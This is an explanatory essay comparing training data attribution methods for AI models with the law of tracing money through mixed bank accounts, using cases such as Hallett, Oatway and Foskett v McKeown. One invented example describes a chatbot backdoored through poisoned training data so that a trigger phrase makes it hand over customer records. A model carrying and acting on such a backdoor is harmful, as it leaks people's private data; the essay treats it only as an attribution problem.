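# Attributing a model's behaviour to one contributor's training data: property tracing, influence functions and unlearning

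## What it means to say that behaviour comes from someone's data

Developers make an AI model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, by running a very large collection of text or pictures through a training program, which adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. The collection comes from many contributors, the people and organisations whose data it includes, with or without their consent. Training data attribution methods score training examples by their contribution to the finished model's behaviour. Engineers use these methods to find out why a model misbehaves. People in legal disputes also have reason to want them, because they seem to offer a way to tie a model's behaviour to one person's data.

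In the first of two invented cases, a company's customer-service chatbot hands over customer records when somebody types an odd phrase, which it never does otherwise. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The company thinks a data supplier planted documents (poisoned data) in the training set to produce the backdoor, and wants the supplier to pay for the damage. In the second case, a chatbot writes good detective stories, and a novelist says the skill comes from her books. She wants payment or, failing that, the removal of her books from the model.

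Real plaintiffs have made a claim in court close to the novelist's. *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment* (Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan, 2025) quotes the complaint in Silverman v. OpenAI, a 2023 suit by the comedian Sarah Silverman and other writers, which described a language model's output as "entirely and uniquely reliant on the material in its training dataset". That is roughly true of the training set as a whole. Tracing output to one contributor's data is harder because of how training works.

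### How training mixes contributions

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine these probabilities. The largest models may have hundreds of billions of weights, according to *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), an account of model deletion for lawyers. For each training example, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and computes a loss, which is large when the model gave that token a low probability. It then computes the gradient, which records for every weight how much the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Moving each weight slightly against its gradient lowers the loss on that example.

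In practice the program takes a batch of n examples at a time, often from many different contributors, and makes a single update from the average of their gradients:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here g₁ is the gradient from the first example, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The program then discards the gradients and moves on to the next batch. At the end there is one set of weights, in which the contributions from different sources are mixed together and nobody can separate them by inspection.

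A developer could in principle log every gradient, though this would take a great deal of storage. Even a complete log would not separate the contributors' effects, as a model with a single weight shows. The model's output is the weight, which starts at 0. Contributor A supplies an example whose right answer is 4, and contributor B supplies one whose right answer is 0. The loss is half the squared error, so each gradient is the weight minus the right answer, and the step size is one half. At the first update A's gradient is −4 and B's is 0. The average is −2, and the weight rises to 1. At the second update the gradients are −3 and 1, the average is −1, and the weight rises to 1.5. With further updates it converges to 2. B's example had no effect at first and began to pull the weight down only because A's example had pushed it up, so the log entry for B at the second update depends partly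 on A's data. In a real model every example's gradient depends in this way on everything the model has already learned from everyone else's data.

### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that behaviour "comes from" a contributor's data may be making any of four claims. The inclusion claim is that the data was in the training set. The effect claim is that the model would have behaved differently without the data. The share claim is that a stated fraction of the model's behaviour or value is due to this contributor. The presence claim is that the finished model still holds the contributor's material and that someone can extract it.

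Suppose the novelist's first book was in the training set and the chatbot plots detective stories well. If the developer retrained the model without her book, the plots might be just as good, because the set contains thousands of other detective novels. In that case her inclusion claim is true, but her effect claim about plots is false. Weinberg raised this possibility in a 2024 blog post on attribution, asking what should follow if a model could unlearn an item (behave as if it had never seen it) and still perform as before.

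Now suppose she invented a slang for her criminals that appears only in her books, and the chatbot uses it. The effect claim is true for the slang, but the presence claim can still be false, because the chatbot may be unable to reproduce even a paragraph of the book, whatever the prompt.

A model can also recite text from a book that the developer left out. The developer might exclude her book but include reviews that together quote the whole first page, and the model could then recite that page because the words were in the training data under other people's names. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes a case that is harder to explain. It counts a text as a member of the training set if the two share even one run of tokens of a chosen length, yet models may complete non-members word for word even under this generous test. A recited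 passage is therefore good evidence that the model can produce the text, but weaker evidence of what the developer included in the training data.

Someone's data can also affect a model that was never trained on it, because developers now tune models on the output of earlier models. The novelist's slang could reach a chatbot whose developer never had her books. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that this practice strains the usual proof of copying in copyright law, where a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the output resembles it.

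A contributor's share is tied even more loosely to the effect of her data. Retraining without her books might prove that the slang depends on them, but it would not establish whether they account for a hundredth of the chatbot's value or a millionth. A convention can also assign a share where there is no effect. If two publishers each supplied a copy of the same novel, removing either copy might change nothing, yet a rule that splits credit equally would give each publisher half. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) found a practical example in schemes that would pay authors according to a computed influence score. Ordinary further training by the developer lowered the authors' computed share, and with it their payment, without any matching loss of their style in the model's writing. The model was small, and it did get worse at predicting the authors' actual text, so it lost some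 of what it had learned from them.

Legal opinion divides most openly over whether training data is present in the model. *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a commentary by the law firm William Fry, reports on the photo agency's case against the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court in London held that the model's weights are not copies of the training data. Wilf-Townsend, writing mainly about language models, accepts that the weights can contain complete or nearly complete copies of parts of the training data, because users sometimes get models to reproduce them. These positions are closer than they sound, because a model may have memorised one text and learned only general patterns from another. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a particular model contains a particular text.

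### Who needs which claim

The company with the backdoor needs an effect claim about particular documents. It gains little by showing that the supplier's files were in the training set if ten thousand other suppliers' files were there too. The company also needs to show who wrote the documents and why, and it will need ordinary evidence for that, such as invoices and server logs, whatever an attribution method reports.

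A developer looking for the same fault is much better placed. It can rank the suspicious examples, remove the worst, retrain if the model is small enough, and see whether the fault has gone. A wrong guess wastes some computing time. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) lists auditing, pricing and data governance, as well as debugging, as uses of attribution. In the first three, the person asking is often an outsider. Most methods need the model's weights and the details of its training. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) notes that a data provider seeking compensation depends on what the developer, who would have to pay, chooses to disclose.

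What the novelist must prove to get paid depends on the legal theory. One possible remedy is disgorgement, which makes a wrongdoer hand over the gains from the wrong. Wilf-Townsend explains that it normally covers the net profit attributable to the wrong, and that the claimant must offer evidence for at least a reasonable approximation of the amount. That is close to a share claim, and one author's share of a large model's training data is very small. The complete works of Shakespeare come to about 1.18 million tokens. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion, which puts Shakespeare at about 0.000009% of the total. Volume is a poor guide to value, since some users want what Shakespeare supplies, but the model could probably still write software or translate documents without his works.

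Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan would avoid the problem by dropping proof of effect. They draw an analogy to a doctor who treats an unconscious stranger and can charge a reasonable fee even if the patient dies, because the law of unjust enrichment counts the service itself as the benefit. Under their proposal, authors would likewise earn a reasonable fee for work that AI companies wanted and had available, and courts would not have to ask whether a given book was instrumental in training or how much weight it had. This would make claims much easier to bring, but the doctor in the analogy did treat the patient. If an author need not show even that the developer used her book, the payment starts to look like a general levy for the benefit of writers, which may be good policy but no longer involves a finding about anyone's data.

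Not every contributor wants money. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) points out that blanket licences might satisfy some financial interests without fine-grained attribution, but a writer trying to build a reputation needs her name attached to her own contribution.

Deletion can require much less proof. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to destroy any algorithm that originated "in whole or in part" from that data. Under such an order, it is enough to show that the data was used in training. Wilf-Townsend objects that the same wording would require the destruction of a large language model over one unlawfully used 500-word blog post, and that no court had yet ruled on the remedy. By contrast, Utsunomiya, Isonuma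 and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that compliance depends on the lineage of the data and not on the outputs, so unlearning a work afterwards cannot cure an unlawful copy made at the start. If they are right, a claimant who can prove inclusion may have a case even if the data never changed the model's behaviour.

Researchers are cautious about these uses. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which presents a method for image generators, warns that attribution scores do not by themselves establish copying or a right to compensation. *GUDA* (2026) uses unlearning to estimate what a group of training images contributed to an output, but cautions that the technique does not guarantee deletion.

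### Why the mixed bank account comes to mind

Courts dealt with commingled property long before machine learning. If a dishonest trustee pays two clients' money into one account and then spends some of it, nobody can tell whose money was spent. Courts developed rules for deciding whose money to treat as spent, so that the clients did not automatically lose everything. They also developed rules for tracing, which means identifying a new asset, such as a house bought from the account, as the substitute for the old one. These rules appeal to the novelist because she too put something identifiable into a mixture, something valuable came out, and she cannot point to her part of it.

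Training examples interact, so their effects don't simply add up like deposits in a bank account. In the one-weight model above, training on both examples brings the weight to 2. Without A's example it stays at 0, and without B's it goes to 4. The leave-one-out effect of an example is the change in the model when the developer removes that example and retrains, so here A's effect is to raise the weight by 2 and B's is to lower it by 2. These effects sum to zero, even though training moved the weight from 0 to 2. Dividing that movement between A and B requires some further rule. Experiments are needed to measure how far large models depart from simple addition, and for some behaviours a sum may be close enough to use.

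As of late 2026, no court appears to have traced anyone's property into a model's weights. The closest example is a request for a constructive trust, an order that treats a defendant as holding assets for the claimant's benefit. Li and Lee (2026), in *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI's unauthorised use of protected data*, report that the plaintiffs in J.L. v. Alphabet asked for one, among other remedies. They filed the suit in California in 2023 over Google's use of personal information and copyright material scraped from websites. They wanted the trust to recover Google's unjust gains, a more familiar target than a model's weights, and Li and Lee report no decision on the request.

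American claimants often fail before they get that far. Federal copyright law pre-empts (displaces) state-law claims that protect equivalent rights, and US courts have often dismissed unjust enrichment claims over training data on that ground. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, reports a recent example. But when the online forum Reddit sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for scraping its users' posts, a federal court held that claims including unjust enrichment and trespass to chattels (interference with another's goods) were not pre-empted and sent them back to a state court (Mondaq, *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted*). The court did not decide whether Reddit owns anything inside Claude. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, argues that weights fall outside copyright's rules on derivative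 works because they are functional, not expressive, and that companies already settle control over them by contract. A data supplier with bargaining power could therefore secure its rights by contract, without having to trace its data into the weights.

Li and Lee note that English law lets a claimant plead unjust enrichment alongside copyright infringement. A novelist suing in London would therefore sooner face the question of what property of hers, if any, went into the mixture. Ann no longer has the £600 she paid in, but the novelist still has her original text because the developer only copied it.

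## Money in a mixed bank account

Suppose Ann gave a solicitor £600 to look after and he paid it into his own current account. He was a trustee, someone who holds property for another person's benefit, and he broke his duty by mixing her money with his. Since then he has spent much of the money in the account and bought some shares. Ann can sue him for £600, but if he is bankrupt she will have to share what he has left with his other creditors and may get only a small fraction of it. She does better if she can identify something he still has and show that he holds it on trust for her, because his creditors have no claim on trust property.

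To do that, Ann has to connect the £600 to the shares. In the House of Lords case *Foskett v McKeown* (2000), Lord Millett distinguished following an asset from tracing it. Following means keeping track of the same asset as it changes hands, as when a stolen painting goes from the thief to a dealer and then to a collector. Tracing means identifying what replaced the asset, as when the thief sells the painting and buys a car. Ann has to trace her money because she can't follow it through a bank account. A balance is a debt that the bank owes its customer. As the Court of Appeal pointed out in a 2019 case, a transfer between accounts strictly moves no property, because the bank just owes one customer less and another more.

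English law has two sets of tracing rules. At common law, an owner can trace money only while it stays unmixed. Equity, which the old Court of Chancery developed to fill gaps in the common law, allows tracing into a mixed account. But the claimant needs an interest that equity recognises, usually because somebody held the property on trust for her or owed her a fiduciary duty (the duty of loyalty that a solicitor owes a client, or a director a company). Ann has such an interest. The novelist whose books went into a chatbot's training set would have to establish one, and it is not obvious how she could, since she may never have dealt with the developer.

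### Three answers from one ledger

The oldest allocation rule comes from *Clayton's Case* (1816), which was not about tracing. Lord Justice Dillon recounted the facts in the Court of Appeal's decision in *Vaughan & Ors v Barlow Clowes International Ltd & Ors* (1991). Clayton was a customer of a banking partnership. One of the partners, Devaynes, died in 1809, and the others went bankrupt the next year. Clayton wanted Devaynes's estate to pay him the balance he had held on the day of the death, so he argued that all his withdrawals after that day had come from later deposits. Sir William Grant disagreed. He said that the sums in a running account form a blended fund, "the parts of which have no longer any distinct existence", and that the only order available is the order of the entries. Money is therefore drawn out in the order it was paid in, so Clayton's later withdrawals had already used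 up the old balance.

Courts later extended this rule to trust money. According to *A critique of the rule in Clayton's Case* (Pawlowski, 2026), the rule applies where a trustee mixes the funds of two trusts in a running account, or where an innocent volunteer (someone who received trust money as a gift, in good faith) mixes that money with their own.

A small example is enough to compare it with the alternatives. A pays £100 into an account, then B pays in £100. The account holder spends £100 in a way that leaves no asset to claim. C then pays in £100. The account now holds £200, but A, B and C are equally innocent and together claim £300.

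Under first in, first out, the £100 that went was A's. A gets nothing, and B and C get £100 each.

Simple proportional sharing, which lawyers call *pari passu*, ignores the dates. Each contributor gets their deposit multiplied by the fraction of all deposits that is left, here £100 × 200/300, or £66.67.

The rolling charge spreads each withdrawal over the people who had money in the account at the time:

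claim after a withdrawal = claim before it × (balance after / balance before)

When the account holder spent £100, the balance fell from £200 to £100, so A's and B's claims each fell from £100 to £50. C's £100 arrived afterwards, so C's claim is still £100.

Lowrie and Todd work through a very similar ledger in *In Defence of the North American Rolling Charge*, then change it so that the account holder, instead of wasting the money, buys a first edition that is now worth five times its price. In the ledger above, the £100 would have become a book worth £500, and there would be £700 to divide.

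| Rule | £100 wasted: A, B, C | £100 spent on a book now worth £500: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | £0, £100, £100 | £500, £100, £100 |
| Simple proportional sharing | £66.67 each | £233.33 each |
| Rolling charge | £50, £50, £100 | £300, £300, £100 |

Every entry in the account is known, yet with the book the rules give A claims that differ by as much as £266.67. More evidence would not help, because there is no fact about whose £100 left the account. A court that picks one of these rules is deciding who should bear a loss or take a gain.

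The obvious complaint about first in, first out is that the result depends so much on who happened to pay first. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1923 that it divides a shared misfortune by "a test which has no relation whatever to the justice of the case", though he later felt bound by authority to apply it. Proportional sharing is also flawed, because C helps to pay for a loss that occurred before C had put anything in. If there is a profitable book, C instead gets part of a gain that C's money cannot have helped to produce. The rolling charge avoids both results, but the standard objection to it is the work involved.

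Lord Greene raised that objection in *Re Diplock* (1948). Executors had distributed an estate among 139 charities under a clause in the will that the House of Lords later held invalid, and the next of kin wanted the money back. The charities had done nothing wrong. Where a charity had mixed the money with its own, the Court of Appeal generally let it and the next of kin share the mixture in proportion. But the court applied first in, first out to Dr Barnardo's, a children's charity that had paid the money into a running current account. Lord Greene thought that spreading each withdrawal over both sides might raise "questions incapable of solution" in an active account, so he preferred first in, first out, which he called a rule of convenience.

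By 1991 the convenience of first in, first out had become doubtful. Around 11,000 investors had paid more than £100 million to Barlow Clowes International and associated bodies, which were supposed to put it into British government bonds. Investigators found 30 genuine deals and 300 fictitious ones on one of the dealing accounts, and some of the investors' money had been spent on a yacht. What was left fell far short of what the company owed. The trial judge had applied first in, first out to several accounts and to the yacht, so an investor's recovery could depend on the day an agent happened to forward a batch of clients' money.

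The Court of Appeal reversed that decision and ordered proportional sharing, though its judges gave different reasons. Lord Justice Dillon thought first in, first out was still the general practice, which his court was not free to abandon. He avoided it by finding, with some hesitation, that the investors had meant to join a common fund. He also doubted that proportional sharing was any fairer in general, since it moves the unfairness from early investors to late ones. Lord Justice Woolf thought a court need not use the rule where it would be impracticable or unjust and a better method exists. He would have presumed that victims of a "common misfortune" wanted to share even if their contracts had promised separate investments. Lord Justice Leggatt, whom Lowrie and Todd quote, thought the rolling charge obviously fair wherever the calculation was not too difficult or expensive. With 11,000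 investors, nobody asked for it. The arithmetic would cost little now, but reconstructing the entries might still be expensive.

English courts have since treated first in, first out as a default that they seldom apply to victims of fraud. Mitchell (2002), in *Tracing*, a message to a mailing list on restitution law, described the High Court's decision in *Russell-Cooke v Prentis* as further eroding the rule's status. Two years later another judge divided a frozen account among the innocent claimants in proportion to their contributions, according to *Commerzbank Aktiengesellschaft v IMB Morgan plc & Ors* (2004), a case summary by the LCCSA, a solicitors' association. Pawlowski asks whether the rule still applies to tracing claims at all.

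A court can share money even more freely when it has no trust to enforce. In the High Court's *The Financial Conduct Authority v Argento Wealth Limited & Anor* (2026), Deputy Master Valentine had to distribute what a regulator had recovered from two failed investment schemes. The judge found that the investors had lent their money, so they had no property to trace, and a statute governed the distribution. The statute allows a "rough-and-ready" method, and the judge chose to share the money in proportion to investment, scheme by scheme. Two of the lenders had paid about £547,000 in cryptocurrency into wallets from which the regulator recovered nothing. They were still entitled to share the £841,763 that remained of other payments into a bank account. Tracing would have given them no share for their cryptocurrency, because it never reached that account. Entitlement under the statute depended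 on having suffered loss from the same wrong, so the distribution was much closer to a compensation scheme for authors than to a finding about where anyone's property went.

### When the trustee did the mixing

In Ann's case, unlike A's, one of the two people with money in the account is the wrongdoer. Victorian judges thought it absurd that the order of deposits should help the wrongdoer.

In *Re Hallett's Estate* (1880), a solicitor named Hallett had sold bonds belonging to a client, Mrs Cotterill, for £2,145 and put the proceeds into his own bank account. He had no authority to sell them, according to *Sir George Jessel*, Norton Rose Fulbright's profile of the judge. He also paid in money from another trust. When he died, the account held about £3,000, which was enough to repay everyone he had wronged if the money he had spent on himself was treated as his own. Under first in, first out,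 much of Mrs Cotterill's money would have counted as spent. Jessel and a second judge, over a dissent, held that a man who may lawfully do something cannot claim to have done it unlawfully. Hallett was entitled to spend his own money but not his client's, so the court presumed that he had spent his own first.

In *Re Oatway* (1903), a trustee's estate relied on this presumption to claim shares he had bought. Oatway had mixed £3,000 of trust money with £4,000 of his own, bought the shares for £2,137 and then squandered the rest. His estate argued that he had spent his own money first, so the shares were his and the squandered money was the trust's. The judge rejected this, holding that a trustee who has kept an investment and squandered the balance cannot treat the investment as his own and the lost money as the trust's.

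How these rules combine depends on the entries in the account. Suppose Ann's £600 went in first and the solicitor then added £400 of his own, making £1,000. He bought shares for £400, which left £600, and then lost £500 at the races, which left £100. Later he paid in £300 of his earnings, so the account now holds £400. The shares are still worth the £400 he paid.

First in, first out would give Ann the shares and nothing in the account, because her £600 paid for the £400 of shares and the first £200 of the gambling, and the rest of the money was his. The presumption in *Hallett*, applied mechanically, would leave her with only £100, because the shares came from his £400 and the £500 he gambled was hers. Under *Oatway*, she can claim that the shares were bought with her money, which leaves £200 of hers and £400 of his in the account before he gambled. He then lost his own £400 and £100 of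 hers, so she ends with £500, made up of £400 in shares and £100 in cash.

Under *Hallett*, a court presumes that a trustee spent his own money when the money is gone. Under *Oatway*, it presumes that he spent the trust's money when the money bought something. These presumptions contradict each other as guesses about what the trustee did, but they are consistent as rules about who should bear the risk of mixing. The American treatise *Scott on Trusts*, in a passage that Lowrie and Todd reproduce, avoids the apparent contradiction by giving the claimant a lien, a charge securing repayment of a fixed sum, over the whole mixed fund and whatever comes out of it. Ann's lien for £600 covers both the shares and the account, so nobody has to decide whose money went where.

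Ann is still £100 short, but *James Roscoe v Winder* (1915) prevents her from taking it from the £400 now in the account. Wigham, who was buying a business, had agreed to hand over to the sellers certain debts that its customers owed. He collected about £455 and kept it in his own account. Within days the balance had fallen to £25 18s, and by the time he died it had climbed back to £358. The sellers could trace only the £25 18s. The rest of their money must have left the account by the day the balance reached that low, and what came in afterwards was different money. The sellers argued for a continuing charge on whatever the account held from time to time. Mr Justice Sargant replied that you must "put your finger on some definite fund". He accepted that a man who tops up a separate trust account may be taken to be replacing what he took, but he saw no sign of that intention in a general account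 which Wigham used for everything. This limit is called the lowest intermediate balance, and in Ann's case it is £100.

A court can use a presumption to choose between versions of events that the account entries allow, but Wigham's entries allowed no version in which more than £25 18s of the sellers' money survived. The same limit applies among innocent people. Lord Justice Woolf noted that if an account becomes overdrawn, people who paid in earlier have no claim on money that others pay in later, though they may still trace into whatever the earlier money bought.

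Courts apply these rules in practice. In the High Court's *L&S Accounting Firm Umbrella Ltd v Shiloh Holdings Ltd* (2026), two directors had diverted their company's money, much of it through personal accounts that they also used for other things, and another company they controlled had bought three properties in Bedford. The judge followed a 2003 decision, *Shalson v Russo*, which allows a victim to claim an investment that a trustee made early from the mixed fund. *High Court Imposes Constructive Trust Over Properties Purchased With Misappropriated Company Funds* (Cooke, 2026) quotes the earlier judgment's explanation that the trustee may otherwise be "left with all the cherries and the victim with nothing". Cooke adds that the claimant accepted the lowest intermediate balance as a ceiling. The claimant got 100% of one property and a little over 90% of each of the others. It did not get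 the rest because nobody had identified the source of some money paid to the auctioneers.

It is less clear whether the claimant can pass over the cash and choose an investment that has gone up in value when the trustee was careless but not dishonest, or when the account still holds enough to repay her in full. In *Turner v Jacob* (2006) the judge applied the *Hallett* presumption where enough money remained, so the beneficiary got back the sum held for her but no share in the gain on a house. The defendants in *Lapome Ltd v Kemp* (2023) asked the court to strike out a claim because they had offered more than it could be worth on that approach, so the court had to consider whether the law on this point was settled.

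Whayman, in *Re Tilley's Will Trusts (1967) and Turner v Jacob (2006)*, discusses an earlier case that bears more directly on training data. Mrs Tilley was the trustee of her late husband's estate, and she mixed its money with her own while building a successful property business. She bought a house for £1,000, partly with a cheque that emptied an account of about £838, of which £179 was trust money. If we ignore her overdraft, some trust money must have gone into that house. But she could have borrowed all she needed, and accountants wrote of another £82 that it would certainly not have affected her dealings. The judge concluded that she had not used trust money to buy the properties, and he allowed no share in their increased value. This is reasoning about effect, because it relies on the fact that Mrs Tilley would have bought the houses without the trust money in her account.

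Whayman notes that the judge did not consider the lowest intermediate balance, and that statements in *Foskett*, which allows a share without proof of effect, would support the opposite result. He explains the outcome by the kind of duty the trustee broke. A beneficiary can recover her money after a mere breach of trust, but she can take the profit only if the trustee was disloyal. In another article, Whayman describes a rival view, that tracing merely links old property to new, whatever the wrong. If someone buys a vase with £50 of their own and £50 of another person's, the other person has a proportionate claim to the vase, and the tracing is the same whether or not the buyer was a thief. This view suits a vase with two known contributions but fits *Hallett* and *Oatway* badly, because the judges in those cases decided where the money had gone by asking who had done wrong.

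### Canada and the United States

The rolling charge has had more success in North America. Lowrie and Todd describe the leading Canadian case, *Re Ontario Securities Commission and Greymac Credit Corp* (1986). A trustee's account held about $4.68 million belonging to a group of companies when he added money belonging to a set of mortgage investors. He moved $4 million to another account, where it remained, and then spent most of the rest, leaving just under $400,000. The companies argued that the whole $4 million was theirs because their money had gone in first. The Ontario Court of Appeal gave them about 85% of each remaining sum and the investors about 15%, matching their shares when the money was mixed.

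The companies also argued, as a fallback, that the court should count everything they had ever paid in, including money that had left the account before the investors arrived. The court refused because the companies could not have a property right in more than the account held for them on the day of the mixing. The same reasoning counts against simple proportional sharing in the ledger above. That method gives A and B £133.33 between them, but at most £100 of their money was in the account when C paid in, so strictly part of what they receive is C's.

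American law reaches much the same result. Section 58 of the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, lets a claimant trace her property into its product, and section 59 covers mixed funds. Against a wrongdoer, section 59 matches withdrawals in the claimant's favour, up to the lowest intermediate balance. Among innocent victims, it recalculates each one's share at every deposit and withdrawal, or divides the fund in proportion to their losses if the evidence is too poor for that. In *Cunningham v Brown* (1924), some investors had got their money back from Charles Ponzi, after whom the Ponzi scheme is named, shortly before his bankruptcy, and claimed that it had been theirs all along. The Supreme Court held that the account had been empty at some point before he repaid them, so they had to return the money and share equally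 with the other victims.

### What a court needs before it can use these rules

Almost all of these methods depend on dated entries. First in, first out requires the order of deposits, the rolling charge requires the balance at every withdrawal, and the lowest intermediate balance rule requires the lowest point the balance reached after the claimant's money was paid in. Only simple proportional sharing works without dates, and it still requires proof of how much each person paid in. A claimant must also apply her chosen method properly to the records. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), the judge rejected the claimant's tracing method.

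The contributions also have to come in a common unit. Pounds are interchangeable, and so are tons of grain of the same description. legalguide.ie's *Proprietary Remedies* explains that where several people store goods in one bulk, their shares change as goods go in and out, much as they would under a rolling charge. In *Re Diplock*, the tracing claim failed against the charities that had spent the money on altering their buildings. Lord Greene observed that an alteration may suit the owner and yet "add not one penny to the value of the house". Even where it does add value, a claimant cannot recover the money without forcing an innocent owner to sell. A novelist's books in a training set are more like the alteration than a bank deposit, because they have gone into improving something that belongs to someone else. However, a developer who took them knowingly could hardly plead innocence as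 the charities did.

Finally, the balances have to add up. In the ledger the three claims always total £200, or £700 with the book. A developer could keep dated records of which documents went into which training batch and count their tokens, and a court could then apply proportional sharing to the token counts. That would divide up the training data, but it would not measure each contribution's effect, because the effects of training examples need not sum to anything useful, as the one-weight model showed.

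The novelist would still have to prove that her books were in the training set before she could rely on the presumption against the mixer, even though the developer did the mixing and kept no account of it. *Hallett* concerned a man with a duty to keep his client's money apart, and the judges used the presumption to decide what had become of money that had certainly gone in. With poisoned data, the presumption could work against the company whose chatbot leaks customer records, since the company may have mixed the documents itself and the supplier it accuses is one of the depositors. The allocation rules also do not assign blame among depositors. When first in, first out treats A's £100 as the money that was spent, A loses £100 without having done anything.

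## Foskett v McKeown: a share without proof of effect

In *Foskett v McKeown*, stolen money had gone into a valuable asset but had apparently made no difference to what the asset paid out. The House of Lords held, by three to two, that the victims were still entitled to a share of the payout.

Timothy Murphy was a property developer. About 220 people paid some £2.6 million for plots of land in the Algarve, Portugal, on terms that the money would stay on trust until they got their plots, or go back to them after two years. Nobody developed the land, and the money was gone by the time the repayments were due. In 1986, before he had any dealings with the purchasers, Murphy had insured his life for £1 million at a premium of £10,220 a year. He paid five premiums, the first two with his own money. The purchasers could show that the last two, £20,440 in total, came from their money. The parties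 disputed the source of the third premium, and the Court of Appeal recorded a finding that roughly £600 of it came from the purchasers. Murphy killed himself in March 1991, and the insurer paid £1,000,580 to trustees, who held most of it for his three children.

The purchasers claimed 40% of the payout, about £400,000, because their money had paid at least two of the five premiums. The children argued that the purchasers should get back at most £20,440 with interest, and perhaps nothing.

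### How the policy worked

The policy would pay £1 million on Murphy's death, or the value of his "units" if that was higher. The units were only entries in the insurer's books, and their value was linked to an investment fund. The first premium bought no units, but each later one did. Every year the insurer cancelled some units to cover the cost of the life insurance. If Murphy stopped paying after two years, the policy would stay in force until the units ran out.

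When Murphy died, the units were worth less than £1 million, so the insurer paid the fixed sum. The first three premiums had supplied enough units to keep the policy going until then. Nair (2015) points out in *Justifying Claims Based on Unauthorised Substitution* that both sides accepted that the insurer would have paid the same amount if Murphy had not paid the last two premiums.

### The case for giving the money back and no more

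The Court of Appeal, by two to one, had allowed the purchasers only a lien for the stolen premiums with interest. Sir Richard Scott compared the premiums to trust money that a trustee spends on a house he already owns. Murphy already had the policy and had settled it on his family before he made the first payment that certainly came from the purchasers' money. Lord Justice Hobhouse thought that the first two premiums alone had bought the payout. Mitchell, writing to the restitution mailing list in 1997, found it hard to reconcile this view with giving the purchasers a lien over the proceeds, since Hobhouse had just said that their money did not produce them.

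The two dissenting judges in the House of Lords also relied on the fact that the purchasers' money had not increased the payout. Lord Hope pointed out that the policy had paid out, so a court could determine why it had paid. The £1 million had been fixed from the start, when Murphy paid the first premium himself. Lord Steyn added that the children were innocent and would have told their father not to use the money if they had known. Both judges would have given the purchasers a share only if their money had increased the value of what the children received.

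This is a reasonable position, but the children had paid nothing for the policy. The legal scholar Lionel Smith had already made this point about the Court of Appeal's decision, quoting a warning from an 1877 American judgment that such a rule would give a thief one sure way to profit, by providing for his family. American courts had dealt with many similar thefts. According to *Tracing Trust Funds into Insurance Proceeds*, Mitchell's 1997 article on the case, most American authorities favoured a proportionate share where stolen money had paid only some of the premiums.

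### Why the majority ignored the effect

Lord Browne-Wilkinson had intended to decide for the children until he read Lord Millett's draft speech, and his change of mind decided the case.

Lord Millett wrote that "the question is one of attribution not causation". The insurer had promised the death benefit in return for the first and later premiums, so he saw the policy as the product of them all, like something bought by instalments. He objected that the children's argument made ownership depend on the order of the payments. If Murphy had used stolen money for the first two premiums and his own for the rest, the same argument would have given the purchasers the whole £1 million.

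He also thought it must be possible to say who owns a policy at any moment, without waiting for later events. In November 1990 nobody knew when Murphy would die. If he had lived for several more years, units from the last two premiums might have been all that kept the policy in force. Lord Browne-Wilkinson agreed that the parties' rights were fixed when the premiums were paid, before anyone knew what would happen.

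The children's lawyers called the 40% share a windfall. Lord Millett answered with the example of a thief who buys a winning lottery ticket with someone else's money. He considered it irrelevant that the thief could have used his own money. Only the owner had the right to decide whether to gamble the stolen money, and the thief took that decision away. Lord Browne-Wilkinson called the dispute "a case of hard-nosed property rights", which left the judges no discretion to reduce the share just because it looked too generous.

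The majority in the House of Lords let the purchasers choose between a share and a lien. If C is the claimant's money, T is the total paid for the asset and V is what the asset is now worth, then, leaving out interest:

claim = the greater of C and (C / T) × V

Here C is £20,440 and T is £51,100. The share is better whenever the asset is worth more than it cost, and on a payout of £1,000,580 it comes to £400,232. If the policy had been worth only £30,000, a share would have given the purchasers £12,000, so they would have taken the lien for £20,440 instead. A claimant who can choose between the two shares in any gain, while the other side bears the first losses. Lord Millett therefore allowed this choice only against a wrongdoer and those who received the asset from him as a gift. If a fund falls short, innocent contributors must share it in proportion to their contributions.

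The three judges disagreed on how to calculate the share. Lord Hoffmann and Lord Browne-Wilkinson used the premiums alone, which gave 40%. Lord Hoffmann said it would not have mattered if the insurer had calculated the payout from "the movements of the heavenly bodies". Lord Millett wanted to divide the part of the payout represented by units according to who had paid for them, and the rest according to premiums. He compared the units to a foreign currency. If two people pay pounds into a dollar account on different dates, their shares depend on how many dollars each payment bought.

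Suppose the units were worth £30,000 at Murphy's death and the stolen premiums had bought half of them. Lord Millett's method would give the purchasers £15,000 plus 40% of the remaining £970,000, or £403,000 in total. Dividing the whole £1 million in proportion to the premiums would give them £400,000. The difference is small because the units were a minor part of the payout. A court dividing the income from an AI model could face a much larger difference, because a contributor's percentage of the training documents may be very different from her percentage of the tokens.

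### Forty per cent of the payout and no effect on it

*Foskett* shows that a claimant can obtain a large share of an asset through tracing even when her money made no difference to what the asset paid out. The purchasers could not have proved that their money affected the £1 million payout, because the agreed facts were against them.

Dividing the payout by effect would also have been difficult. Nair explains that the policy would have lapsed if Murphy had missed either of the first two premiums. The leave-one-out effect of each was therefore the full £1 million, and the two effects add up to twice what the insurer paid. Shares based on premiums always add up to 100%, but they only measure what people paid in.

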